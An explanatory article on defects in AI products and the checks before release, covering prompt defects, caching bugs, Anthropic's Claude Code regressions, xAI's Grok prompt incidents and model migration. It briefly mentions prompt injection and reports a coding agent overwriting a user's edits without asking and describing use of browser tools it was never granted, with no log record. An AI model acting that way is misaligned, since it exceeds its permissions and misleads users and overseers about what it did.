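# Defects specific to AI systems, how they differ from ordinary software bugs, and the checks made before release

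## What counts as a defect when part of the product is a trained model?

A software defect, or bug, is a flaw in a product that can make it behave in ways its makers didn't intend. Most methods for finding defects before release assume that somebody can say what the right output should be. Machine learning weakens that assumption. Programmers write the rules of an ordinary program by hand, but a machine-learned model gets its rules from training, which adjusts a large set of numbers until the model's output fits a body of examples. Chat assistants, coding tools and transcription services combine such a model with much ordinary code, so they can fail in the ways ordinary software does and in some new ways.

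### An ordinary bug

Kästner's textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (2025) describes a function that computes a taxpayer's deductions. A comment above the code lists the inputs (a positive adjusted gross income and the customer's expenses), the output, and the part of the US tax code that sets the rules. The comment and the tax code together form the specification, a statement of what the product should do that people can judge its behaviour against. Suppose a programmer mistypes one threshold and a customer's deductions come out $400 too high. The mistyped threshold is the defect, and the wrong total is the failure, the visible wrong behaviour that the defect produces. The defect could sit in the code for years without causing a failure if no customer's income reached that threshold.

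To catch the mistake, a tester runs the function on a known case and compares the result with a figure an accountant worked out by hand. That figure is the test oracle, which is whatever testers use to judge whether an output is right. If a change makes the function fail a test it used to pass, that failure is a regression. Programmers rerun old tests after every change to catch regressions.

In ordinary software, a wrong result for a single valid input is a bug, Kästner writes, even if the developers decide that fixing it would cost too much. A date function that is right for 95 percent of dates is therefore defective. A specification can also be wrong for the customer. A function that returns the next day's date in the Gregorian calendar may be correct and still useless to someone who needed the Hebrew calendar. Verification means checking a program against its specification, and validation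 means checking whether it meets the customer's need.

### The path of one question through an AI product

*Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?* (Shao, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a study of 100 open-source applications, uses the question "How about Ottawa?" to show how much the right answer depends on the surrounding product. Someone using a travel assistant wants to hear about the scenery, while someone using a data-analysis tool wants statistics.

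The question first reaches the application code, the ordinary software around the model. This code assembles a prompt, which is all the text the model receives for one reply. The prompt usually opens with a system prompt, which the product's maker writes and applies to every conversation. The maker might use it to tell the model to act as a travel adviser and keep its answers short. The earlier turns of the conversation follow, in which the user has just asked about a weekend in Montreal. Many products also search a store of documents and add the passages closest to the question. All of this has to fit into the context window, the most text the model can take in for one reply, so the application code may shorten or drop older material.

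The application code then sends the prompt to the serving system, the machines and software that run the model. A language model is a trained program that continues text one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of one. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The serving system usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the text and runs the model again. One reply about Ottawa may therefore open with the canal and another with the museums.

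Finally, the application code reads the reply. It may display the text, or look for a city and two dates in a fixed format and pass them to a hotel search. In products called agents, the reply can also contain a request to use a tool, such as a web search or a change to a file. The code runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, repeating these steps until the task ends.

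A defect can sit in any of four places along this path:

- the prompt and the application code that assembles it, for instance when the code drops the turn that mentioned a weekend trip;
- the handling of the output, for instance when the hotel search expects dates in one format and the reply contains another;
- the serving system, where a fault can stop the model from running or spoil what it computes;
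- the trained behaviour of the model, for instance a habit of agreeing with whatever the user proposes.

Earlier research often used broader categories. *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2023) separates bugs that affect the machine-learning components from bugs that affect the rest of the system. Even with finer categories, people still disagree about particular cases. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, read 3,037 actively discussed reports from four agent projects and found 255 bugs that appear only when the model gives a particular kind of reply and the surrounding code handles it badly. In one report, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had overwritten a user's own edits to a file without asking. The user proposed that the application code check the file's version before applying a change. An OpenAI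 developer answered that the team had tried this, and that the problem needed a solution "at the model level". In 116 of the 255 cases, developers joined the discussion but did not settle where the fix belonged.

*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) covers bugs in code that a language model writes. These are a different subject, because the product being tested is the generated program, not the model.

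### What the model changes

Kästner compares the tax function with a function that transcribes speech. Its comment reads, in effect, "return the text spoken in this audio file". That describes the task, but a tester can't use it to decide whether a particular transcript is good enough, such as whether it should keep every "um" or how many misheard technical terms are too many. These details are missing because people use machine learning precisely when they cannot write the rules down.

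Prompts have a similar weakness. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares a prompt to source code, except that its author writes in ambiguous everyday language and a probabilistic model carries it out. The paper defines a prompt defect as an error or shortcoming that makes the output deviate from the user's intent. Intent is a much less definite standard than a tax code, because it may exist only in somebody's head, and two users of the same travel assistant may want different things from the same question.

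Without a full specification, the hard part of testing is the test oracle, the means of deciding whether an output is correct. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, illustrate this with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. If it returns "false" for 1900, anyone can confirm the answer by looking up the rule that years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400. For most real programs, nobody knows the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of effort. Researchers call this the oracle problem. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, consider machine learning an especially bad case because people build these systems to answer questions whose answers are not already known.

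Testers have substitutes, but each misses certain defects. Mughal and Bilal sort them by what a tester would cite to defend a verdict: a written specification, the existing code, a separate program for the same task, an earlier version, a person's criteria, a crash or malformed output, or the learned knowledge of a language model. A test that treats the existing code as correct will catch later changes but miss any bug already there. Their review covers 83 studies in which language models help produce test oracles for software, and just over half of those oracles use no specification. They can work where nobody has written one, but a developer who disputes a verdict has less to check it against.

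Many tasks also have a wide range of acceptable answers. Ten good summaries of one email discussion may have almost no sentences in common, so comparing a reply with a stored answer is a weak test of its quality. The usual alternatives, according to Kästner, are measuring similarity to a reference text, asking people to judge, or checking single properties such as length or factual accuracy. Each is only a partial check, and a wrong answer can look just like a right one. Silent errors, in which the agent seemed to run normally and no warning appeared, were the largest group in Chen and colleagues' collection, accounting for 108 of the 255 bugs. In one, Codex reported that it had started a program, opened the browser's developer tools and inspected the network traffic. The user had never granted access to those tools, and the log held no record of their use. A tester who read only the reply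 and not the log would have passed it.

The same prompt can also produce a good reply on one run and a bad one on the next because of sampling, and numerical effects inside the serving system can add to the variation. A few passed runs are therefore weak evidence that a product handles a prompt reliably. If it fails on 1 percent of runs of a given prompt, and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs all pass is 0.99 to the power *n*. Ten runs will all pass about 90 percent of the time, and a tester needs roughly 300 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. Regressions are also harder to recognise, because if the failure rate rises from 1 to 3 percent, 97 percent of runs still pass.

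Randomness explains only part of the difficulty. Most predictive models, as Kästner points out, return the same output every time for the same input, yet their testers face the same trouble because they lack a specification. Switching off sampling makes a doubtful answer easier to repeat but doesn't show whether it was wrong.

Finally, a model's decision logic comes from training, so a programmer can't correct it by editing one line of code, as they could with the mistyped tax threshold. Zhang and colleagues describe low accuracy as typically a joint effect of the training data, the program that runs the training and the software library it uses. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) note in *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* that developers fix a model by retraining it on additional data, and that a model that gets one input wrong usually gets many very similar inputs wrong too. Correcting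 only the reported example would therefore achieve very little.

### Is a single wrong answer a bug?

In the testing literature, Zhang and colleagues formally define a machine-learning bug as "any imperfection in a machine learning item" that leads to "a discordance between the existing and the required conditions". The item may be the data, the learning program or the framework. They based the definition on the standard one for software bugs, and software-engineering researchers have widely adopted it. However, it depends on knowing the required conditions, and when a model has no specification, it is unclear who has required what.

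When testers apply the definition to a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, every mismatch between the model's prediction and the correct label becomes a bug, and by the tradition of software testing, developers should ideally fix them all. Ghamizi and colleagues object that a model does not have to be correct every time, and that errors are tolerable while their share stays within a "statistical envelope". They keep the word "bug" but change the purpose of looking for bugs to improving the model.

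Kästner goes further and recommends dropping the term "model bug". When physicians use a model to help detect cancer in radiology images, everyone involved expects some wrong predictions. One wrong prediction is therefore no reason to reject the model, and a model that is right on 90 percent of the test images might be pretty good. The model should be judged by whether it fits its purpose, and one accuracy figure is not enough to determine that. If one screened patient in 2,000 has cancer, a program that always predicts "no cancer" is right more than 99.9 percent of the time but misses every patient who has it.

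A strong practical argument for this view is that if every wrong answer were a bug, every model would have an endless supply of them, and the word would not help in deciding what to release. But tolerating errors can also hide a real flaw. Kästner cites a voice assistant that misidentified 35 percent more words from Black speakers. When a test set contains few recordings from the affected group, the problem barely changes the overall accuracy figure. The book recommends measuring accuracy separately for each group that matters, which is close to looking for defects without calling them that.

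The opposing position starts from a written standard. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the models in the company's products should behave, including how they should resolve conflicting instructions and what they should refuse. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". When training inadvertently teaches a model something inconsistent with the document, the company treats it as "a serious bug" and changes either the behaviour or the document. OpenAI can change the document because it writes the standard itself, whereas a tax-software firm cannot amend the tax code to match its software.

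The two positions are closer than their wording makes them seem. Kästner's argument is about models for which nobody can write down the correct output. OpenAI uses "serious bug" only for something a model has learned in training, not for each stray reply. It also gives more ordinary reasons why its models depart from the Model Spec: the text usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of the present, no training covers every situation, and models can apply what they learned in training to new situations in ways nobody intended.

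Distinguishing failures from defects resolves most of the remaining disagreement. A single reply that breaks a clear written rule is a failure, however accurate the product is overall. To establish a defect, someone must also show that the failure recurs or find the flaw in the prompt, code, serving system or training that caused it. Where no rule exists, the only test is whether the product is fit for its purpose, and one disappointing answer is very weak evidence that it isn't.

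### Published specifications as a standard

OpenAI has turned its Model Spec into an evaluation, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that test 225 points in the text. In one, the developer limits the model to one haiku per reply and the user asks for three, so a compliant reply contains only one. A language model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliance. GPT-4o, the oldest model in the comparison, complied on 72 percent of prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89 percent, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87 percent.

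So even a test built on written rules produces a rate, which is broadly consistent with the fitness view. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the score weights trivial and serious rules equally and the prompts cover only simple, everyday text conversations. Older models are also tested against rules that OpenAI wrote after training them.

Most rules are harder to apply than the haiku rule. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three models judged 5,000 replies against the Model Spec. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 percent of them as problematic, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5 percent and OpenAI's o3 35.5 percent. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers checked the disputed cases and attributed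 most of them to different readings of the principles rather than carelessness. In one case, the judges disagreed about whether a reply that deliberately gives only part of the information breaks the rule about being factual. The study sought out difficult cases, so judges probably disagree less about everyday replies. But the choice of judge also matters on broader tests. *SpecEval* (2025), which measured models against the published guidelines of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, found that Gemini 2.0 Flash was consistently lenient and GPT-4.1 was the strictest, and that both slightly favoured their own output under their own company's guidelines.

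Sometimes the defect is in the specification. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) presents a method for checking a specification's text for inconsistencies, whereas most earlier work took the text as given and tested only whether models complied. If two clauses require incompatible things in the same situation, no reply can satisfy both, and retraining the model will not help. Mughal and Bilal argue that, in software generally, a defective specification can deserve less trust than a well-tested program that already does the job.

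A model specification also leaves out much of a product. OpenAI says its specification describes the model, not the entire product, which includes features such as memory and monitoring. The document covers how a model should treat a developer's instructions but not what a good answer to "How about Ottawa?" would be, so the maker of the travel assistant has to specify that.

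## What goes wrong in prompts and in the code that assembles them?

*Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers often write a prompt as fixed text with gaps that the application code fills at run time. In one example, a developer instructs the model to choose a reputable link from a list of search results, and the code inserts the user's query and the results. The fixed text, the inserted material and the code that joins them can each contain a defect.

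### Source code without a compiler

Prompts resemble source code, the text of a program, but they don't get the automatic checks that catch many programming mistakes before code runs. A compiler, which translates source code into instructions for the machine, stops with an error if a line is malformed or uses an undefined name. Many languages also have types, which state what kind of value each variable holds, so the compiler can reject an attempt to multiply a customer's name by a date. A language model, however, will continue any text it receives, even if a paragraph is missing or two of the rules can't both be obeyed.

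Tafreshipour and colleagues give an example from a code-writing tool. Its developer changed the prompt's opening instruction to request code in chunks of 150 lines instead of 400, but didn't change the last line, which told the model to generate the next 400 lines. The program ran as before, with no warning that the two instructions conflicted.

Ordinary code also limits how far a change can reach. If a programmer edits the function that computes tax deductions, the function that prints addresses still works as before, unless it uses the edited function or shares data with it. Prompts have no such boundaries, because the model computes each next token from all the text before it. An instruction about length can therefore affect the quality of the reasoning. Even harmless-looking additions can make a model less reliable. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that as more requirements were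 added to a prompt, models met each one less reliably on average, and the effect was stronger in smaller models.

Prompts are awkward to review. In *Understanding Prompt Management in GitHub Repositories*, Li and Masri (2025) studied 24,800 prompts and noticed that they are a poor match for GitHub's line-by-line way of managing text. A reviewer can see which line of a prompt has changed, but not how the change will affect the model's handling of the other lines.

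### Six kinds of prompt defect

Tian and colleagues sort prompt defects into six categories. The examples below are theirs.

| Category | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and intent | A user writes "Generate test cases" without a format, scope or criteria | Trivial tests that omit important cases |
| Input and content | The prompt wrongly states that a function always returns a positive integer | An answer that follows logically from a false premise |
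| Structure and formatting | The prompt opens a block of code and never closes it | The model treats later instructions as part of the code |
| Context and memory | An early instruction not to change the database's structure no longer fits in the context window | A later suggestion changes the structure |
| Performance and efficiency | A request to summarise a large program sets no limit on length | A slow, expensive reply of 10,000 tokens |
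| Maintainability and engineering | A developer corrects a prompt in one file and misses a copy in another | Two parts of the product give inconsistent results |

The second category also includes prompt injection, a security flaw in which the model follows instructions hidden in text it was only supposed to read.

Tian and colleagues built the taxonomy from research papers and from the prompting advice of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon. They did not count defects in real products, so the taxonomy is useful as a checklist but doesn't show which problems are common. They expect the importance of each category to change as models improve. In their view, whether a prompt is defective depends on the model, context limit, sampling settings and standard of acceptance, so a prompt that works with one model can be defective with another.

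They recommend reading the prompt for clarity and consistency, which would have caught the disagreement between 150 and 400 lines. They also recommend running it many times on the intended model with realistic inputs, because reading it won't reveal that a rule about length has damaged the model's reasoning.

### How developers change prompts

Tafreshipour and colleagues traced 1,262 prompt changes in 243 open-source projects up to August 2024. Prompts tended to grow, with 30.1 percent of the changes adding a component, such as an instruction or an example, and 8.8 percent removing one. Developers made most of the changes while building new features. Only 21.9 percent of the messages saved with the changes mentioned the prompt, and most of those were as vague as "Update prompts". A later developer who finds an odd sentence in a prompt will often have no record of why it is there. Tian and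 colleagues warn that someone may then delete it and bring back the defect it was meant to prevent.

Tafreshipour and colleagues looked for contradictions by having a language model flag suspicious edits, then reviewed the 205 flagged edits and confirmed 15. In one prompt, the developers had asked for chapters of "a meaningful length and not short", then added "Keep it short!" further down. In another, someone had changed "Buy some movies" to "Watch some movies" but left the tag marking the action as a purchase. The 15 cases are about 1.2 percent of all the changes, and the true share may be higher because nobody reviewed the edits the model didn't flag.

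Checking whether the edits had worked was much harder. The researchers could run tests on only seven of the 101 projects with a documented prompt change. Many of the others had no tests for the parts that used the model, or needed user input, databases or outside services to complete the prompt. The model's replies changed as intended in four of the seven projects, stayed the same in two and changed in an unintended way in one. Seven projects are too few to estimate how often prompt edits fail, but it is more worrying that the edits in the other 94 could not readily be checked.

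Large commercial products use much longer prompts. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) collected 407 system prompts from 62 companies and estimated that about 58 percent of the words concern tools and procedures, against about 5 percent for safety policy. It concludes that a system prompt is closer to a configuration file than to a statement of values. Most of the prompts were leaked or reconstructed, and the researchers could not verify them. Their firmest evidence on how prompts change comes from the versions of the Claude Sonnet prompt that Anthropic published itself. Anthropic added or removed an average of 1,319 words between one release and the next.

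Patsakis and colleagues also found that 286 of the 407 files contained both language calling for brevity and language calling for thoroughness. The two may apply to different situations, so these files do not necessarily contradict themselves. Prompts can also go out of date because they contain dates, web addresses and model names. One file attributed to Anthropic's Cowork agent named 15 models.

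### Lost history and broken caches

The model receives only the parts of the earlier conversation that the application code includes in the prompt. Once a conversation outgrows the context window, the code may drop the oldest turns, summarize them or search them for passages that seem relevant, and each method can lose something important. In an example from Tian and colleagues, a programmer asks at the start for tests written with pytest and later receives tests written with a different tool. In another example, a user complains that "this fix" didn't work, but the prompt doesn't identify which of several fixes the user means. Including everything can also cause problems, even when it fits, because the model can miss the one important event in a whole log file.

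When a reply doesn't follow an instruction, the code may have left the instruction out of the prompt, or the model may have received it and failed to follow it. The reply looks the same in both cases, but a saved copy of the final prompt shows whether the instruction was there. If it is missing, the fault is in ordinary code, and a programmer can write an ordinary test for the repair. If it is present, the developer can try repeating it nearer the end of the prompt or moving it into the system prompt, but has to run the model to see whether that helped.

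Code that alters the history can also make a product more expensive. Many companies that sell access to models offer prompt caching, in which the serving system stores its computation on the beginning of a prompt and reuses it when a later prompt begins exactly the same way. If a single character changes, nothing after it can be reused. *Silent and Costly* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a document-search program, PrivateGPT, whose developers had put the current time, down to fractions of a second, at the front of the system prompt. No two prompts began alike, so the cache never helped. The developers fixed this by giving the model only the date. In another project, OpenClaw, code that removed old images from the conversation after three turns changed text that the cache had already stored.

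The study covers 120 caching defects from ten popular open-source agents, and 108 of them produced no error. The answers were still right, so tests of them passed, and the only symptoms were higher bills and slower replies. One project, Hermes-Agent, rebuilt its system prompt on every turn, which raised its costs by roughly 75 percent. Zhang, Guo and colleagues wrote a tool that looks for such defects by inspecting the code without running it. The tool found 32 previously unknown cases in 571 other projects, and the maintainers had confirmed 21 of them by the time of the paper.

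### Claude Code in March and April 2026

A caching change at Anthropic also made answers worse. In early March 2026, the company began investigating complaints that Claude Code, its coding agent, had become worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which Anthropic published that April, traced the complaints to three unrelated changes, including the caching change. The three changes also affected Anthropic's Cowork product and a toolkit for building agents, but not programmers who called the models directly through the company's programming interface.

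The earliest change was a product choice about the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, it set the default to high, and some users then waited so long for replies that the screen appeared frozen. In internal evaluations, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results with much shorter delays on most tasks, so on March 4 Anthropic made medium the default and explained why in a message inside the product. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, and on April 7 the company restored high effort, calling the March change "the wrong tradeoff".

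The software had worked as its makers intended, and the evaluations had correctly predicted a small loss of quality. Its makers misjudged how much that loss would matter to customers, a validation failure that no test of the code could have found.

The second change contained an ordinary logic error. Claude Code's application code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation history, so the reasons for its file edits and tool calls remain available on later turns. If a user leaves a session idle for long enough, the stored computation for its prompt expires, and the serving system has to process the whole history again when the next message arrives. To reduce this processing, Anthropic intended the code to remove the old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, then go back to sending the full history.

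The version that Anthropic released on March 26 removed the model's earlier reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the code removed even the reasoning from the current task. The model had less and less record of why it had done anything, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Because the code kept changing the history, the cache also stopped matching, which Anthropic believes is why some customers used up their allowances unusually fast.

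Several human and automated code reviews missed this error. So did unit tests (which check small pieces of code separately), end-to-end tests (which run the whole product), further automated verification, and daily use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them changed how the product displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on April 10. Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty change again. When given all the relevant code, the newer Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

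Anthropic called the idle session a "corner case", but the programmer Simon Willison doubted that it was rare. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a commentary with the same title as Anthropic's account, Willison (2026) counted 11 such sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones. He is an unusually heavy user, so his habits are weak evidence about the average customer. But a test suite of short, fresh sessions would not have covered most of his use.

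Only the third change was a prompt defect. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, which Anthropic says makes it better at hard problems but uses more tokens. While preparing to release the model, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited it to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested the change internally for several weeks, found no regression on the evaluations it had chosen, and released the line with the model on April 16.

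During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations after each removal, a method called ablation. One evaluation showed that the length limit caused a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20. The company did not explain how limiting the length of prose made the models' code worse. A likely reason is that the model uses the text between tool calls to help work out what to do next, so limiting that text also limits its reasoning. Anthropic added that the line caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, which would make the problem harder to catch by reviewing the line alone.

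Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic had trouble telling the early complaints from normal variation in feedback, and at first neither its staff's own use of the product nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. Anthropic says specific, repeatable examples from users made the diagnosis possible. This is the company's own account, and apart from the 3 percent figure it gives no measure of how much worse the product became, but it is unusually informative about which checks failed. The problems have since led Anthropic to test system prompt changes more broadly.

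### Grok's instructions in 2025

Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies publicly to users of the social network X. Three times in 2025, its replies caused a scandal and xAI blamed a change to the chatbot's instructions.

In February, users noticed a line in Grok's system prompt that told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had added it without asking anyone (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). The company removed the line after users pointed it out, which Babuschkin took as evidence that publishing the prompt worked. Publishing it did allow users to detect the change, but only after the change had reached the public.

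On May 14, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering questions about baseball, animals and taxes. xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company as saying that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented in this incident", which means an employee could release a change without review. *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa* points out that xAI didn't disclose the wording or the person responsible. Grok described the instruction to users, but a chatbot's account of its own prompt may be fabricated.

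Around the same time, Grok expressed doubt about the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* reports that xAI attributed this to the same unauthorised change, but The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) says xAI had not clarified whether the two were connected.

In both February and May, the model apparently followed the new line in its prompt. xAI had failed to control who could change the prompt. xAI gave a different cause for the July incident, in an account that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) summarises and a page titled *groks instructies* reproduces in full. According to that account, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, the company updated some code that ran before the model received its prompt, and the update unexpectedly added old instructions that xAI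 had stopped using. Over the next 16 hours, Grok published antisemitic posts and praised Hitler. xAI's staff noticed the problem on the morning of July 8 and switched the bot off at 3:13 that afternoon.

xAI then used ablation to find the lines responsible and named three. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. The company concluded that these lines led Grok to put engagement above its other values and to echo whatever was already in a thread, including hatred. Telling a chatbot to match the tone of a conversation would be unremarkable in many products. On a social network with extremist users, it was dangerous.

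xAI says it usually evaluates each new model alone and then tests it again as part of Grok, with the system prompt and tools in place. It doesn't say in the statement whether the July 7 update went through those tests. US lawmakers asked about this, and about what checks the company had introduced after May, in the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by the office of Senator Hickenlooper. If the explanation is right, testing the prompt as written would not have been enough, because the code was sending the model a different one.

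There is good reason to doubt that xAI's explanation is complete. xAI had deliberately changed Grok's published prompt over the July 4 weekend, days before the incident. According to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), the new text instructed Grok to treat viewpoints from the media as biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Neither instruction is among the old ones that xAI later blamed. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such systems respond, and that Grok's training on posts from X probably also played a part.

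The historian Angus Johnston called xAI's account "easily falsified", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*. KnowTechie explains that Johnston had found cases in which Grok started the hateful content without provocation. Those cases are hard to reconcile with xAI's claim that Grok merely echoed other people's posts. They fit better with the line about giving offence, which xAI also blamed, or with the deliberate change to the published prompt. The two sets of instructions may also have reinforced each other. xAI published its conclusions but not its experimental results, so outsiders can't tell how Grok would have behaved with the July 4 text alone.

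### Prompts written for one model

A prompt can also become defective without being edited, when the model it was written for is replaced. Developers usually write prompts by trial and error, adding a sentence when the model does something wrong and stopping when the results look right. The finished prompt therefore has no instructions for what the model already did well without them. A new model with different training may behave differently by default, and may follow a loosely worded instruction more literally or infer less about what the developer meant.

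In *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe how this affected their company's product, Tursio, which turns plain-English questions into database queries. They had built it on OpenAI's GPT-4-32k and adjusted the prompts until every test passed. When OpenAI announced it would retire that model, they ran the same prompts on two successors. GPT-4.1 passed 98 percent of the tests and GPT-4.5-preview 97.3 percent. With GPT-4.1, a question about a trend "over time" no longer produced results in date order, because nobody had explicitly asked for that. GPT-4.5-preview sometimes added remarks such as "could not find", which the program reading its output couldn't interpret.

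OpenAI had warned of this in its guide to GPT-4.1, which says that the model follows instructions more closely and that "implicit rules are no longer being as strongly inferred". Tripathi and colleagues therefore spelled out the implicit rules. The old prompt for extracting search filters was a few short sentences with some examples. The new one fixed the output format, told the model to infer columns that the user hadn't named, and said what to return if there were no filters. With the new prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the newer models, since the developers had tuned the old prompts to pass these tests on the old model, but most products are in the same position when their model changes.

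Larger experiments support the explanation. *What Prompts Don't Say* compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Meta's Llama 3, checking how well each met a list of requirements when the prompt stated them and when it didn't. Most updates left behaviour stable or improved it, but performance fell in 22.9 percent of cases. It fell by more than 20 percent for 5.9 percent of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. When the prompt didn't ask for text that was easy to skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48 percent less likely to produce it than the May version, and a developer might not notice the change of version.

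Average scores can hide such losses. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined five updates within model families and found that an update can raise average accuracy while the new model fails on questions that the old one answered correctly. No single measurement, such as the new model's confidence, reliably predicted which ones. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), models judged whether search results were relevant. For nearly all of the six model families, a detailed prompt with a scoring rubric led to far more regressions after updates than a simpler prompt did.

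Product makers often can't avoid the problem by staying with the old model, because the company that runs it will eventually switch it off. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for changes that moved programs away from retired models and estimated that 82 percent of these changes came after the shutdown date. In 94 percent of cases, developers had to edit source code, usually because they had written the model's name directly into it. Only 8 percent of the changes Kim matched to a retirement mentioned revising a prompt, and 4.5 percent mentioned an evaluation or regression tests. These figures come from developers' short descriptions, so they probably miss some testing. Even so, most developers seem to have replaced one model's name with another and assumed the prompt would still work.

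In 14 of the 180 genuine migrations that Kim's assistants checked by hand, the application code had hidden the old model's removal by catching the error and showing the user something else, such as an apology or an empty result. One program for identifying dog breeds had answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

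## What goes wrong in the model's output and in the code that receives it?

Suppose a company uses an AI product to pay its suppliers. The application code puts the text of each invoice into a prompt and asks for the due date and amount as JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange labelled values. For an invoice of $1,250 due on March 31, a good reply would be `{"date": "2026-03-31", "amount": 1250.00}`. The code reads the values and schedules a payment.

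A model that supplies payment amounts to a program might give the wrong amount, or give the right amount in a form the program can't read. The program might also pay whatever amount it receives without checking it. These failures need different fixes, and one product can have all of them.

### Checking one invoice

A reply in the wrong form is the easiest defect to detect. The model may write a sentence instead of a record, leave out the date, or give it as "end of March". A few lines of ordinary code can check that the reply is valid JSON and contains a date and a number. If the check fails, the code can ask the model again or pass the invoice to a person.

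Without such a check, the program may crash or carry on with bad data. Shao and colleagues found both problems in h2oGPT, a document-processing application whose finance module required a JSON record ending in a market price and its time. The model, GPT-3, sometimes used a different notation, which the module couldn't decode. At other times the JSON was valid, but the price had no dollar sign or the time was in the wrong format, so the software malfunctioned later.

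The table shows how a format check would treat five replies in the invoice example.

| Reply | Result of the format check | What else could catch the error |
|---|---|---|
| `{"amount": 1250.00}` | Fails: no date | Not needed |
| `{"date": "end of March", "amount": 1250.00}` | Fails: not a calendar date | Not needed |
| `{"date": "2026-03-31", "amount": -1250.00}` | Passes, unless a rule requires a positive amount | A limit on the allowed values |
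| `{"date": "2026-03-31", "amount": 1520.00}` | Passes | Comparison with the invoice |
| `{"date": "2026-03-31", "amount": 1250.00}`, when the invoice gives no due date | Passes | Comparison with the invoice |

If a model returns $1,520 for an invoice of $1,250, a format check won't catch the error, because both are valid numbers. The developer could add code that searches the invoice text for the amount, which would catch the error if $1,520 isn't there. But that code would still accept the subtotal before tax if the model returned it instead of the amount due, because the subtotal is also on the invoice.

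The harm from a wrong amount depends on what happens next. If a clerk compares each payment with the invoice, the error takes a minute to correct. If the code pays automatically, the supplier receives the wrong sum. Application code that pays without this comparison is therefore defective, even if every reply from the model so far has been correct.

### Forcing the output into a format

Asking for JSON in the prompt makes a JSON reply likely but not certain. With a stricter method, the serving system picks each token only from those that fit the required format. After the label "amount", for instance, it allows digits but not the word "about". If the software is correct, every finished reply has the right format, but a reply that reaches its length limit may still stop partway through the record.

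This method doesn't ensure that the amount is correct, and it can even encourage fabrication. If the format requires a date and the invoice has none, the model has to make one up. The developer can avoid this by allowing an empty value and telling the model when to use it.

Some requirements are also hard to express as a format. The task-planning application babyAGI was supposed to keep a list in order when updating it, but Shao and colleagues found that it often rearranged the items, even though the list was still well-formed. They saw no general remedy for incompatible output and advised developers to write task-specific code, such as code that tracks every item in the list.

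### Defects in 100 applications

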